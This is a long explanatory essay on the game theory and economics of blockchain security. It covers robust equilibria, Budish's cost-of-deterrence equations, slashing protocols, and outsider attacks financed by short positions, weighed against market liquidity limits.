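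A (*k*,*t*)-robust equilibrium combines the two. Take any coalition *C* of at most *k* participants and any separate set *T* of at most *t* participants who behave in some arbitrary way *a*. Then for every member *i* of *C*, and every joint deviation *d*,

*u*ᵢ(*C* follows the rules, *T* does *a*) ≥ *u*ᵢ(*C* does *d*, *T* does *a*),

where everyone else follows the rules on both sides. With *k* = 1 and *t* = 0, this is the ordinary Nash equilibrium.

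Abraham and colleagues wanted to allow for participants whose payoffs a designer would not expect. Some users of Gnutella, a file-sharing network, evidently had such payoffs. Nearly 70 per cent of users shared no files, as a simple model of self-interest would predict, but the top 1 per cent of sharing hosts supplied nearly half of all responses.

The main results concern secret sharing, in which a dealer splits a secret into pieces and a certain number of them are needed to reconstruct it. When all of them are needed, each participant wants to learn the secret but might prefer that the others did not, and so is tempted to collect the others' pieces without sending one. The solution is to repeat the exchange many times. In each round the participants receive new pieces, which encode the real secret with probability α and are worthless otherwise. They cannot tell which until they have exchanged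 them. If anyone withholds a piece, the exchange ends for good.

Suppose a participant values the outcome at 1 if everyone learns the secret, 3 if they alone learn it and 0 if nobody does. If α is the chance that withholding a piece leaves them alone with the secret, and otherwise nobody learns it, withholding is worth 3α on average. Cooperating is worth 1, so cheating gains them nothing as long as α is at most one third. But if the participant has a buyer for the secret and values being the only one to learn it at 10, cheating is worth about 3.3 when α is one third, and the protocol fails. The designer therefore has to know the payoffs to choose α.

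Abraham and colleagues also found a way around this. If the coalition contains fewer than a third of the participants, the dealer can split the secret so that the honest participants can reconstruct it without the coalition's pieces, and even correct false ones. The same protocol then works whatever the participants' payoffs, provided that nobody prefers not to learn the secret. Allowing for *t* unpredictable participants requires *k* + *t* to be less than a third of the total. The designer no longer has to guess at payoffs, but must accept a limit on the number of colluding and unpredictable participants, much like the limit on faulty ones in ordinary Byzantine fault tolerance.

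Robust equilibria are hard to achieve. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* notes that *k*-resilient equilibria generally do not exist when *k* is greater than 1. Azouvi and Hicks report a proof by Clement and others that no protocol can be robust in this sense if any computer may crash and communication is both necessary and costly.

Naderi and Gramoli (2026), in *STAKE*, nevertheless built a ledger on an approximate version of this equilibrium, in which a participant can gain at most a negligible amount by colluding. Their protocol rewards members of an attacking coalition for betraying it. An informer pretends to join, collects the others' contradictory signatures and submits them as evidence, and the network pays the informer from the stakes it confiscates. This lets the protocol work when just over a third of the participants are honest, whereas classic designs need more than two thirds.

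Naderi and Gramoli still need each participant's stake to be large enough relative to the coins they could double-spend. They also assume that honest participants are evenly spread across the network, which makes it increasingly difficult for attackers to keep them apart while spending the same coins many times. The attackers in their model pay bribes out of what they steal, but someone with a large bet against the currency could afford to pay more.

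### A game between designer and attacker

In the models above, each participant decides whether to cheat. *Rational Protocol Design* (Garay, Katz and colleagues, 2013) instead considers an outside attacker who can corrupt participants. The designer first publishes a protocol, and the attacker then studies it and chooses the most profitable attack. The attacker earns a stated amount for each kind of security breach, such as reading private data or falsifying a result, and pays for each participant corrupted. The designer tries to minimize the most the attacker can gain.

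Garay and colleagues applied this to groups that compute a joint result from private data, such as rival companies calculating an average salary. If corrupting participants costs enough compared with the value of a breach, a protocol can be secure without any fixed limit on how many the attacker may corrupt. If it costs too little, some computations cannot be made secure. Even then, designers can use the framework to find a protocol that leaves the attacker with the smallest achievable profit, which they cannot do with an all-or-nothing definition of security. Most of the results require the designer to know only upper or lower bounds on the attacker's gains, but one requires exact figures.

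A single attacker can represent a coalition of any size, so the framework does not assume that participants act separately. It still depends on the list of payoffs, and Azouvi and Hicks criticise it for leaving out attackers who are not rational.

Badertscher and colleagues used the framework to explain why nobody had broken Bitcoin, although large groups of miners had enough combined power to do so. Their attacker earns block rewards and transaction fees and pays for equipment and electricity. They prove that when every block pays a fixed reward, no coalition has a reason to deviate, however much of the computing power it controls, as long as the remaining miners follow the rules. With transaction fees, the result holds if enough users pay the maximum fee. It fails for some other fee patterns, because a powerful coalition could maintain two versions of the chain and collect unusually high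 fees on both.

These conclusions are strong because they replace the usual assumption that honest miners hold a majority. But Badertscher and colleagues treat miners and users as separate groups, so a transaction affects a miner's payoff only through its fee. Alice, who rewrote the ledger to get Bob's car for nothing, was both a miner and a user, and their calculation leaves out what she gained from the car. They also leave out bribery and assume that an attacker benefits from an attack only if it brings a financial return.

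Avarikioti and colleagues have since tried to use incentives for only part of the problem. They assume that just under a third of validators are Byzantine and the rest are rational, so none is honest. Before accepting a payment, a customer forwards the validators' signed certificate to record-keeping computers and waits for twice the longest possible message delay. If a conflicting certificate turns up, the customer accepts neither version. This ensures that no two honest customers accept conflicting ledgers, whatever the validators do, provided that messages arrive within a known time and at least one record-keeper is honest and always online.

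Incentives are still needed to keep the ledger moving, because a customer who has seen a conflict is permanently frozen. Avarikioti and colleagues prove that this will not happen if the attacker's spare funds are at most one validator's stake minus the maximum fees in a block. With a stake of 100 coins and maximum fees of 5, for example, the limit is 95. A richer attacker may be able to halt these customers' payments, but not reverse those they have already accepted.

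### Whether participants calculate at all

All three frameworks assume that at least some people compare payoffs and choose the highest. In his 2014 essay, Buterin questions whether the person running a computer is the right unit of analysis. Most users never check the software they install. They pick a program that looks trustworthy and leave its settings alone, so a protocol's behaviour depends on the software's developers as well as its users. Those developers have their own goals, including profit, reputation and staying out of jail.

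This inertia can help a network. BitTorrent users upload files to strangers even though this uses their bandwidth and exposes them to legal risk. Buterin attributes this mainly to the program's default settings, which most people are too lazy to change. He makes a similar argument about early forms of proof of stake, in which a validator could profit by voting for several competing chains at once. Ordinary users would do this only if someone wrote and advertised software for it. Companies that hold other people's coins are a greater danger, because they have the technical skill to vote several times and do not own the coins that would lose value.

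Shared software can also make thousands of computers fail together. Buterin recalls that a 2010 bug let someone create a vast number of bitcoins out of nothing, and developers took nine hours to repair the ledger. In 2013 two versions of the software disagreed about which blocks were valid, and the network split for six hours. During the split, someone double-spent $10,000 worth of bitcoin at a payment company. Both failures began in the software, rather than with miners deciding to break the rules for profit.

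Despite these doubts, Buterin warns that relying on particular features of human psychology is "a dangerous game", because education and culture can change people's habits. He defends simple economic models as a basis for design because the desire for money is powerful and likely to last, but he urges designers to check whether a few software providers could undermine the result.

Azouvi and Hicks are less satisfied with the models. They found that most proposals for new ledgers left incentives for later work, and that many of those with an incentive scheme used equilibrium concepts that ignored irrational participants. Only two of the ledger designs they surveyed considered robustness in Abraham and colleagues' sense. They also question the value of calling a currency incentive-compatible when anyone can add new incentives afterwards, such as through a contract on a different ledger. They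 think the field mainly lacks evidence of how useful its existing models are in practice, and they recommend learning from experiments, as behavioural economists do.

However, observing miners may not settle the matter. Azouvi and Hicks mention a Bitcoin mining pool (a group of miners who combine their computing power) that once held more than half of the network's computing power and then gave some up. If the pool feared that users would lose confidence and Bitcoin's price would fall, its incentives worked as Nakamoto had hoped. But it would have done the same if its members had thought it wrong to hold so much power.

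## How much it costs to make honesty pay

Even if every participant wants only money and has no bets or loyalties outside the network, users have to pay miners enough that they would not earn more by cheating. Budish derives this amount from three short equations in *Trust at Scale* (*Quarterly Journal of Economics*, 2025).

### Three equations

Let *R* be the reward for adding a block, *N* the number of machines mining honestly, and *c* the cost of running one machine for the time it takes to add a block. Each machine earns *R*/*N* on average. Anyone may start or stop mining, so if machines earn more than they cost, people add more of them, and if they earn less, people switch some off. Mining settles where *R*/*N* = *c*, or

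(1) *Nc* = *R*.

For example, if the reward is $250,000 a block and each machine costs $1 a block to run, there will be 250,000 machines. If there were only 200,000, each would earn $1.25 a block and newcomers would join. If there were 300,000, each would earn 83 cents and lose money.

Now suppose an outsider considers a majority attack that would yield *V*. The outsider needs *A* times as many machines as the honest miners, where *A* is more than 1, and has to run them for *T* blocks. The attack loses money if

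(2) *ANcT* > *V*.

Since *Nc* equals *R*, the network is safe from this outsider only if

(3) *R* > *V*/(*AT*).

Users pay *R* at every block, whether or not anyone attacks, while the attacker needs to collect *V* only once.

If an attack lasts 10 blocks and yields $1 billion, and the attacker barely outnumbers the honest miners, so that *A* is about 1, the reward must exceed $100 million a block to deter it. Budish reports that Bitcoin's miners have received about $250,000 a block in recent years, so the reward would have to be 400 times as large. At the actual reward, running enough machines for 10 blocks would cost about $2.5 million, and any larger prize would make the attack worthwhile.

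An attacker with a bare majority of the computing power would usually need more than 10 blocks to overtake the honest chain, so Budish calculates what share would make an attack cheapest. In his main example, recipients wait six blocks before handing anything over, and the attacker spreads fraudulent payments over another six. The cheapest attack uses 59 per cent of the total computing power, lasts 14 blocks on average and costs the equivalent of 20 block rewards. With 51 per cent, it would last about 57 blocks and cost nearly three times as much. To deter the cheapest attack, the reward for each block must therefore be at least 5 per cent of what the attacker stands to gain. The table shows how the result changes with the time the attacker needs to make the payments and wait for the goods.

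| Time for payments and waiting | Minimum reward per block, as a share of the prize | Yearly cost of deterring a $1 billion attack |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 26.74% | $14.1 trillion |
| 1 hour | 8.55% | $4.5 trillion |
| 2 hours | 5.00% | $2.6 trillion |
| 1 day | 0.57% | $301 billion |
| 1 week | 0.09% | $48 billion |

Waiting longer helps a great deal, but Bob would have to keep Alice's car for a week after she paid for it. With the two-hour figure, deterring a $40 billion attack would cost about $105 trillion a year, roughly the world's economic output in 2023.

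### What the equations leave out

The attacker also collects the secret chain's block rewards once that chain replaces the honest one, and in the 10-block example they repay the whole $2.5 million. Budish proves that the net cost of an attack is zero if the attacker's machines are as efficient as everyone else's, the puzzles do not get harder during the attack, and the currency keeps its price. He considers these conditions unrealistic. If the attacker's costs were 20 per cent higher than those of honest miners, for instance, the same attack would cost $500,000 after rewards. That is still far less than equation (2) gives, so the equation can overstate a network's security.

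Comparing an attack's cost with its payoff can also understate how hard the attack is. An attacker has to assemble the machines, find people willing to trade enormous sums, and escape with the proceeds. Readers of *The Economic Limits of Bitcoin and the Blockchain* (Budish, 2018), an early version of the argument, objected that at the time nobody could double-spend a billion dollars. Budish replies that his claim is conditional: if large banks and companies come to depend on such a network, they will make payments worth stealing.

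*V* is the least certain number in the calculation. Budish tries tying it to ordinary use by assuming that an attacker can double-spend an hour's worth of average payments. Security would then cost 30 per cent of everything honest users send if recipients wait an hour, or 3.3 per cent, close to credit card fees, if they wait a day. An attacker would presumably choose larger-than-average payments, which would raise these figures.

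### Who pays, and whether the work can be useful

Under equation (3), the cost of protection rises in proportion to the money protected, whereas lengthening a cryptographic key costs its owner almost nothing. Budish credits Buterin with an early statement of this point. In a 2016 essay, Buterin complained that in proof of work, attacking and defending cost the same, "so there is no defender's advantage".

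Bitcoin holders fund part of the miners' reward through newly issued coins, which dilute the value of their own, and people who send payments fund the rest through fees. The number of new coins per block halves about every four years and fell to 3.125 in April 2024. *A Game-Theoretic Foundation for Bitcoin's Price* (2025) describes the concern that fees will not make up the difference. Each user benefits from the security that other people's fees buy, so has a reason to pay as little as possible.

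Budish's main example implies a fee of $25,000 per payment to deter a $1 billion attack, since a Bitcoin block holds about 2,000 payments. A block that held a thousand times as many would lower the fee to $25, provided the extra traffic did not give attackers more to steal. Users could instead settle small payments elsewhere and record only occasional large ones on the ledger, but they would then need some other reason to trust whoever handled the small payments.

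Another idea is to replace Bitcoin's otherwise useless puzzles with work that someone will buy, such as running AI models. Critics object that an attacker could sell this work too and so attack for next to nothing. *The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work* (Pass, 2026), which Pass wrote while consulting for Pearl Research Labs, shows why free entry prevents this. Suppose a machine costs $1 a block to run and earns 40 cents from selling its output. People will add machines until each earns only 60 cents a block from mining, so a $250,000 reward will support about 417,000 machines, compared with 250,000 if the output couldn't be sold. An attacker who matches them pays 60 cents per machine after selling the output, or $250,000 a block in total, the same as if the work were useless. Useful work may therefore give society something for its electricity, but the cost of an attack still depends on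 the reward.

### Guards, police and courts

Budish compares Bitcoin with a bank that relies entirely on security guards. A robber at an ordinary bank has to get past the guards and also risks arrest and prison. Bitcoin has only the guards, so it needs enough of them on duty at all times to defeat the most profitable attack. The same guards protect the purchase of a cup of coffee and a billion-dollar transfer.

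Police and courts are cheaper because they can protect many places at once. A police force can cover thousands of banks unless robbers attack them all together, and a credible threat of prison can deter people without a court having to try them. Budish puts US spending on police, prisons and courts at about $300 billion a year. Even with everything the American financial industry earns for its workers and investors added, his total is roughly $1 trillion, or at most 0.1 per cent of the value of the industry's transactions.

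This comparison relies on the assumption in Budish's model that a court can always identify who cheated and collect a fine. An anonymous miner abroad may escape both identification and the fine. If the authorities could identify and punish such a miner, Bitcoin would be much cheaper to protect, but it would depend on the governments that Nakamoto hoped to do without.

Businesses also behave well because cheating could lose them customers and years of future profit. Miners lack this motive because, under equation (1), free entry leaves them with no profit beyond their costs. A miner who rents machines therefore loses nothing by giving up mining after an attack.

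### Expensive machines and the danger of collapse

A miner who owns Bitcoin's specialised chips may have much more to lose, since the chips can do little except compute one hash function. Ordinary computers are a poor substitute; Budish estimates that all of Amazon's cloud computing would provide about 0.05 per cent of Bitcoin's computing power. An outside attacker would therefore have to acquire specialised machines, which would have only scrap value if the attack destroyed confidence in bitcoin.

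Budish values the machines in use at about $12.5 billion, close to their retail price. An outsider who bought as many for an attack and then lost them all would lose about 2,500 times the $5 million needed to run them. If attackers expect this loss, deterring a $100 billion attack costs just over $100 billion a year, instead of about two and a half times the world's annual output. Budish suggests that the expected loss may explain why nobody has carried out a majority attack on Bitcoin, although attackers have hit several smaller currencies.

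Mining machines could lose all their value even if the currency kept some of its own, because mining income has to cover electricity before it gives the owner any return on the machines. Budish assumes that equipment accounts for 40 per cent of mining costs, so a permanent 20 per cent fall in the reward's value would halve the machines' value, and a 40 per cent fall would make them worthless.

But this protection works only if an attack would badly damage the currency. Otherwise, thieves can keep valuable machines and the attack is cheap. A collapse in bitcoin's price would leave thieves worse off, but it would also harm everyone who holds bitcoin or mines honestly, and it may attract saboteurs. A hostile government, a competitor or a trader with a short position might value the collapse at more than $12.5 billion. The published abstract of Budish's article calls protection through collapse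 "hardly reassuring". In a 2018 paper, Budish predicted that someone would attack Bitcoin if it became important enough, for example as a store of value like gold.

Designers also can't count on an attack crashing the currency's price, since Budish and colleagues report weak evidence that double spends do this. They describe another deterrent proposed by Bitcoin's supporters, in which users respond to an attack by agreeing to change the hash function, making every existing mining chip useless. This would punish the attacker even if the price held, but it would ruin honest miners too. It would also be hard to repeat. Buterin observed in 2016 that users can make the specialised chips useless the first time, but after that the attacker can strike repeatedly.

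### Punishing attackers and sparing everyone else

Budish and colleagues ask whether any network could make attackers lose money without hurting anyone else. They call an attack cheap if the attackers' coins and machines are worth as much afterwards as before. They call a protocol "expensive to attack in the absence of collapse", or EAAC, if it meets two conditions while the market prices of coins and machines stay fixed:

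honest participants can recover at least what they invested;

after any attack that produces conflicting ledgers, the attackers recover less than they invested.

Holding prices fixed means that a price crash cannot count as the punishment. Slashing is supposed to satisfy both conditions, but Budish and colleagues prove that it cannot do so in two common circumstances.

No protocol can be EAAC against attackers with half of the resources if it has to keep working when honest participants go offline without warning. Suppose two groups hold equal resources and never hear from each other. Each must keep adding payments, because the other might have gone offline. If one group is malicious, it can build its own ledger in secret and publish it later. A newcomer then sees two equally plausible histories and cannot tell which group was hiding. Any rule that punished the malicious group would punish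 the honest one if their roles were reversed. Bitcoin and proof-of-stake networks that follow the longest chain in the usual way therefore cannot be EAAC against such attackers.

The other is that messages may take arbitrarily long to arrive. If the connection between two honest groups breaks, a malicious group of equal size can send them conflicting information, and each will confirm a different version of the ledger. The attackers can then sell their stake and leave before the honest groups can communicate. Attackers with a third of the resources can therefore avoid all punishment, including the losses from a later crash.

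Budish and colleagues also designed a proof-of-stake protocol that does satisfy both conditions. It requires honest validators to stay online, attackers to hold less than two thirds of the stake, and messages to arrive within a known time. In an emergency, that time might be a day or a week, and people could also contact one another outside the network.

Each block in this protocol needs signatures from validators holding two thirds of the stake, so if two conflicting blocks both pass, validators holding at least a third of the stake must have signed both. An extra round of voting ensures that honest validators receive the incriminating signatures promptly. The protocol locks stake for longer than the maximum delay, so the attackers cannot withdraw theirs first. The honest validators then agree on a new starting point for the ledger and confiscate the attackers' stake.

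The attackers may keep part of their stake. If validators have staked 300 coins in total and the attackers own 150, they need to sign conflicting blocks with only 100 and can keep the other 50, a third of their stake. With 190 coins they could keep 90, or 47 per cent. In general, attackers who hold a share *s* of all the stake, where *s* is at least one third, can keep (*s* − 1/3)/*s* of their own.

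The definition requires attackers to lose some of their investment, but it does not compare that loss with their gains. Budish and colleagues explicitly exclude the proceeds of double spends and short positions. The theorem shows that a network can punish attackers selectively, but it does not show that the punishment is large enough to deter them.

The theorem also covers conflicting ledgers but not attempts to stop the network. Validators with more than a third of Ethereum's stake can halt it by staying silent, and nobody can prove they did so deliberately, since they may have lost their connection. Ethereum fines silent validators, but slowly. Budish calculates that stopping the network for a day would cost the attackers 0.09 per cent of the total honest stake, and stopping it for a week 4.68 per cent. Designers can raise the two-thirds limit on punishable attacks by requiring more signatures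 for each block, but then a smaller group can halt the network.

Validators may also get close to these limits without anyone planning an attack. A single service, Lido, controlled about 30 per cent of Ethereum's stake in 2023, according to *Scarcity Is Not Enough* (Maleki, Sainz and colleagues, 2026). They say such concentration arises because people can reuse stake and mining machines. Someone who buys enough stake to match a thousand small validators can keep that influence for ten years without buying it again. Budish would still count the interest that the money could have earned elsewhere as a cost. But Maleki and colleagues conclude that changing the voting rules alone will not prevent influence from becoming concentrated.

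### Cheap entry makes attack cheap

Many designers try to prevent this concentration by making it easier for newcomers to join. In *The Permissionless Catch-22* (2026), Rosenthal argues that this helps attackers too. He imagines volunteers who build an open network to preserve political satire that powerful politicians want removed. Each computer stores only fragments of the collection, so no owner holds an identifiable work and there is no central library to sue.

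The network becomes secure only when many independent volunteers run computers for it, so they try to make running one cheap. But a politician's agents can then join just as cheaply. The volunteers have to buy equipment and pay to run it indefinitely, while the agents can rent many computers from a cloud company for a single attack.

Proof of work and proof of stake limit this tactic by making influence expensive, so designers again face the costs in Budish's equations. Rosenthal adds that attackers may not need to supply any computers. Most participants run the same software, or versions that share components, so an attacker who inserts malicious code into a shared component could take over the volunteers' machines.

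## How a bet placed outside the network changes an attacker's payoff

Budish and colleagues proved that a network can punish attackers selectively, but they did not account for what attackers might earn from a fall in the currency's price. Traders routinely profit from falling prices, and an attacker can do the same. An attacker who has bet on a fall may attack in order to cause a crash that would ruin an ordinary thief.

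### Short positions and put options

A short position is a trade that profits when a price falls. Suppose Carol borrows 10 coins when each is worth $100 and sells them for $1,000. If the price drops to $60, she buys 10 coins for $600, returns them to the lender and keeps $400, less the lender's fee. If the price rises to $150, she has to spend $1,500 to return the coins and loses $500. Her possible loss has no limit, because the price can keep rising.

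A put option limits the buyer's loss. According to Bitfinex's *The Rise of Bitcoin Options*, the buyer pays a premium upfront for the right to sell an asset at a fixed price before a set date. Suppose Carol pays $5 for the right to sell a coin at $100. If the price drops to $60, she buys a coin, sells it for $100 and makes $35 after subtracting the premium. If the price rises, she lets the option lapse and loses only the $5.

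Most people who bet on cryptocurrency prices use perpetual futures, contracts that follow a coin's price and never expire. A trader deposits only a fraction of the position's value, and some exchanges allow positions worth up to 125 times the deposit. Chitra (2025) reports in *Autodeleveraging* that centralised exchanges handled about $58.5 trillion of these contracts in 2024, compared with $17.4 trillion of trading in the coins themselves.

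Carol can make any of these bets without owning the currency. Nakamoto's argument for honest mining depends on an attacker's wealth falling along with the currency, but a short position can reverse this. A 2025 survey of attacks on cryptocurrencies, also titled *SoK*, gives a formula for the profit of an attacker who owns *A* coins and has borrowed and sold *B* more. If the price falls from *i* to *l*, the profit is (*i* − *l*)(*B* − *A*), before other costs. An attacker who owns 100 coins and has sold 300 borrowed ones gains as much from a crash as someone who owns none and has sold 200.

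### The Goldfinger attack

*The Economics of Bitcoin Mining, or Bitcoin in the Presence of Adversaries* (Kroll, Davey and Felten, 2013) introduced the term "Goldfinger attack" for an attack meant to damage a network because the attacker profits, in money or otherwise, from the damage itself. The name comes from the 1964 film *Goldfinger*, in which the villain plans to make the gold in Fort Knox radioactive so that his own gold will be worth more.

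Kroll and colleagues considered three kinds of attacker: a government trying to enforce its laws or stop money laundering, a protest movement opposed to the currency on political or social grounds, and an investor with a large short position. In 2013 all bitcoins together were worth just over $1 billion, and Kroll and colleagues saw no way to build a short position large enough to pay for an attack. They also doubted that protesters could raise the money. That left governments as the most likely attackers, especially since US officials wanted to shut down Silk Road, an online market where people bought illegal goods with bitcoin.

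Kroll and colleagues modelled the attack as a game between Auric, who values the currency's destruction at *A*, and Bond, who represents its users and values its survival at *B*. Bond first decides how much to pay miners. Auric can then destroy the currency by outspending Bond. If *A* is less than *B*, Bond pays the miners *A* and Auric has no reason to attack. If *A* is greater than *B*, protection would cost the users more than the currency is worth to them, so Auric destroys it. Users therefore must pay what amounts to a tax equal to Auric's gain from destroying the currency, even though that gain may have nothing to do with the network.

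Bond may not know *A*. Suppose the currency is worth 100 to its users and Auric's gain is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 200. If Bond pays the miners *x*, the currency survives with probability *x*/200 and leaves the users with 100 − *x*. Bond's best choice is to pay 50, and the currency then survives only 25 per cent of the time. Auric might not have to attack, because a credible threat could frighten users into selling. The lower price would reduce the value of mining rewards, so miners would switch off machines and make an attack cheaper.

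The same paper finds that mining rewards encourage miners to copy one another, whether or not this is honest. Kroll and colleagues call a rule for choosing which block to build on monotonic if, whenever someone extends the block it selects, it then selects the new block. Following the longest chain is one of infinitely many such rules. Each is a Nash equilibrium because a miner who departs from it risks producing blocks that others ignore. Miners settled on the longest chain because the original software used it. If a group with most of the computing power announced another rule, the remaining miners would have a financial reason to switch.

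### Ford and Böhme's argument

Kroll and colleagues described people who might want to destroy Bitcoin. Ford and Böhme argue more generally, from three premises, that a rational outsider can profit by breaking an open network that relies on its participants being rational.

The network is open, so anyone can join anonymously, although joining may cost something, as mining and staking do. The attacker could be anywhere in the world, so the network's security cannot depend on the police finding and punishing them.

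Someone outside the network can raise or borrow, at least for a while, as much money as the network controls, because the network is not the largest economic power in the world.

The network's safety depends on some behaviour not occurring. Bitcoin, for example, depends on nobody using most of the computing power to rewrite the ledger. The behaviour only has to make failure noticeably more likely. If no such behaviour existed, the network would be safe even with Byzantine participants, and its designer would not need to assume that participants are rational.

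Suppose a newcomer arrives after the network has become valuable. Founders and early users already own much of the currency, so following the rules will earn the newcomer only a small fraction of its total value. The newcomer instead looks for behaviour that would break the network and acquires the machines or stake needed to carry it out, while gradually building a short position on a separate market that will survive the attack. When the newcomer attacks, people see the network fail in a way they had thought impossible, the price falls, and the short position pays out.

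The network's designer would regard this newcomer as Byzantine because the attack loses money inside the network, but the attack is a rational investment once the outside bet is included. Ford and Böhme conclude that a network secure only against rational participants is insecure, and that designers might as well plan for Byzantine participants from the start.

They call their argument a "rough and informal sketch" and give no formula, but a simple one shows what it depends on. Let *N* be the size of the short position, *q* the probability that the attack breaks the network, *d* the fraction by which the price then falls, and *c* the cost of the bet as a fraction of its size. Let *K* be the attack's other costs, including lost stake and honest income, minus anything the attacker steals. The attack pays on average if

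*N*(*qd* − *c*) > *K*.

If *qd* is greater than *c*, a large enough bet makes the attack profitable, whatever *K* is. Slashing and expensive machines raise *K*, but the network's rules cannot limit *N*.

Ford and Böhme have a good reason to expect *qd* to exceed *c*. The newcomer knows an attack is coming, while the traders on the other side think failure is unlikely and so charge little to take the bet. But if those traders came to expect attacks, they would charge more, and once *c* reached *qd* no bet of any size would be profitable. However much money the newcomer has, the traders must also be willing and able to accept a bet as large as *N*.

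### How large the validator's bet must be

The validator in the earlier example had 100 coins at stake and needed an outside gain of more than 85 coins to make an attack worthwhile. Suppose a successful attack would lower the currency's price by 40 per cent, and betting on the fall costs 5 per cent of the size of the bet. The validator then gains 35 per cent of the short position, valued at the price before the attack, so a short position of about 243 coins (85/0.35) is enough. If the validator uses put options, the premium is only about 12 coins.

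The required bet changes with the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Short position needed to break even, in coins |
|---|---|
| None | 243 |
| The price falls by 20% | 567 |
| The price falls by 10% | 1,700 |
| The network requires a stake of 200 | 529 |
| The attack works only half the time | 633 |
| The validator escapes slashing | 71 |

The row for an attack that works half the time assumes that the network slashes the validator whether or not the attack succeeds, and that the price does not move if it fails. In the last row, the validator keeps the 100 staked coins, but they lose 40 per cent of their value.

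The attacker's payoff depends heavily on how far the price falls. If it falls by only 5 per cent, the cost of the bet uses up the entire gain. Budish and colleagues found little evidence that double spends crash a currency's price, so an attacker could not assume a fall of 40 per cent. Doubling the stake helps, but every honest validator then has to lock up twice as much money, and an attacker can respond with a larger bet.

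### Whether the premises hold for Bitcoin

Bitcoin is clearly not the largest economic power in the world. *Rational Censorship Attack* (2025) assumes only that the network does not control too much of the surrounding financial system, and agrees that short selling then makes incentive compatibility questionable. Bitcoin also depends on nobody misusing a majority of the computing power.

Openness is harder to judge because anyone may mine, but an outsider may not be able to buy enough machines to attack the network. Rosenthal examines this difficulty in *Sabotaging Bitcoin* (DSHR's Blog, 2025), which responds to a 2024 paper by Farokhnia and Goharshady. They argued that options and futures give people a reason to attack Bitcoin, and that an attacker might not need a majority of the computing power, since someone with 30 per cent could keep trying until a lucky run of blocks overtook the honest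 chain.

To control 30 per cent of the network's power with new machines, an outsider would have to add about 43 per cent to the existing total. Rosenthal estimates that this would take two years of output from Bitmain, the dominant manufacturer, beyond what is needed to replace old machines. The new machines would draw about 9.5 gigawatts, nearly twice the planned capacity of a huge data centre that Meta is building in Louisiana. Bitmain would know the buyer, and other miners would notice the shortage. So although Bitcoin's rules let anyone join, an outsider could not join on this scale quickly or anonymously.

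### Who would take the other side

The market for bets on bitcoin is much larger than it was in 2013. Kaiko's *Measuring Risk in Crypto Options* reports that outstanding options on one fund, BlackRock's iShares Bitcoin Trust, were worth $1.5 billion within a day of their launch in November 2024 and $53.3 billion on 9 October 2025.

*Breaking Blockchain Rationality with Out-of-Band Collusion* (Zhang, Bastankhah and colleagues, 2023), which Ford co-authored, describes the 2019 argument as relying on financial instruments that were "either non-existent or not well-established" in cryptocurrency markets. The paper presents a new version based on bribes instead. The market for such bets has grown since then, which weakens this objection for bitcoin, though it may still apply to small currencies that few people trade.

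Farokhnia and Goharshady estimated that the machines for a majority attack would cost $6.77 billion and noted that yearly trading in bitcoin derivatives (options and futures) was more than a thousand times larger. Yearly trading greatly overstates how much one person can bet at once, because traders can buy and sell the same contract many times. Open interest, the total value of contracts outstanding at one time, is a better guide. Rosenthal considers an outsider who spends $7.5 billion, wants to earn twice that and expects the price to fall by 20 per cent. The attacker would need to short about $83 billion of bitcoin, around one and a half times the $56 billion peak in open interest that Rosenthal uses for comparison.

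A large bet also moves the price. Harvey, of Duke University, estimated that selling 100,000 bitcoin, then worth $11.8 billion, could push the price down by 25 per cent, according to Morningstar's *Gold vs. Bitcoin*. An attacker who borrowed and sold that many coins would receive less and less for each one, and part of the expected crash would happen before the attack began. Harvey nevertheless believes people underestimate the risk of a majority attack.

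### Whether the bet would reveal the attack

Ford and Böhme assume the newcomer can build the short position slowly enough to avoid attention. *Betting Against Bitcoin* (Onishchenko, 2026) offers some support for this, finding that short sales of US funds that hold bitcoin predicted falls in those funds' prices for up to five trading days. This suggests other investors take days to absorb what short sellers know. But these were ordinary trades, and a bet large enough to pay for an attack would be much more conspicuous.

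Waiting is also risky. When a bet goes badly, the exchange closes, or liquidates, the position before the losses exceed the trader's deposit. DSHR's Blog considers a short position worth ten times the deposit, on an exchange that liquidates a position once it is worth fifty times what remains of the deposit. A price rise of about 8 per cent would trigger liquidation. If an attacker had opened such a position on the first of each month in 2025, the exchange would have liquidated nine of the twelve before the month ended.

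An attacker who bought put options would avoid liquidation, because they could lose only the premium. But the options might expire before the attack succeeded. An attacker with 30 per cent of the computing power would need 17 days on average, and would have a 95 per cent chance of succeeding within 34 days.

### Whether the exchange would pay

The profit on a short position comes from traders who bet that the price would rise, and in a crash some of them can't pay. Chitra illustrates this with a trader who deposits $1,000 and takes a $10,000 position. The exchange plans to liquidate the position if the price falls by 9 per cent, while the deposit still covers the loss. If the price falls by 12 per cent before the exchange can act, the trader loses $1,200 and someone else has to cover the missing $200.

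The exchange first uses its insurance fund. If that runs out, it closes some of the winning traders' positions, so they collect less than they would have earned. This last resort is called autodeleveraging. Exchanges that together handle well over 95 per cent of trading in perpetual futures choose which positions to close by ranking them on profit multiplied by leverage (the ratio of the position to the deposit). An attacker's very profitable, highly leveraged short position would be among the first to be closed.

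On 10 October 2025, during a sharp fall in cryptocurrency prices, the exchange Hyperliquid closed $2.1 billion of positions in this way within 12 minutes. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) notes that several major exchanges used the same measure during the crash. Chitra estimates that Hyperliquid took $45.0 million to $51.7 million more from winning traders than it needed to cover the losses. An attacker who caused a similar crash might still collect a large sum but could not count on receiving the full amount.

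### Comparing the attack's cost with the cash it could yield

Wang, Wu and Neumueller (2026), in *LASB*, combine these obstacles into one estimate. They argue that an attacker may be able to rewrite the ledger without being able to turn that power into cash. Their liquidity-adjusted security budget (LASB) is

LASB = cash the attacker can withdraw / cost of the attack.

An attacker who wants money will lose it, even if the attack works, when the cash they can withdraw is less than the cost of the attack. For Bitcoin on 8 January 2026, Wang and colleagues estimated the cost at $24.1 billion and the withdrawable cash at about $1.02 billion. The ratio of cash to cost is 0.042, so the attacker would recover about four cents for every dollar spent.

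To estimate the cash, they find the largest short position that someone could open and close without exhausting insurance funds, driving away other traders or breaking position limits. They assume that the attacker captures half of the price fall on this position. They then take the smallest of this result and separate limits on what exchanges can pay, how much trading the market can absorb and how much the attacker can conceal. More willing traders would not help the attacker, for example, if the exchanges could not pay out.

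As the attacker's bet grows, there are fewer people to trade with. Market makers, the firms that continually offer to buy and sell, lose money when they trade with someone who knows that a crash is coming. In the model, they watch for unusual trading, update their estimate of the probability of an attack, and withdraw sharply once that estimate passes 15 per cent.

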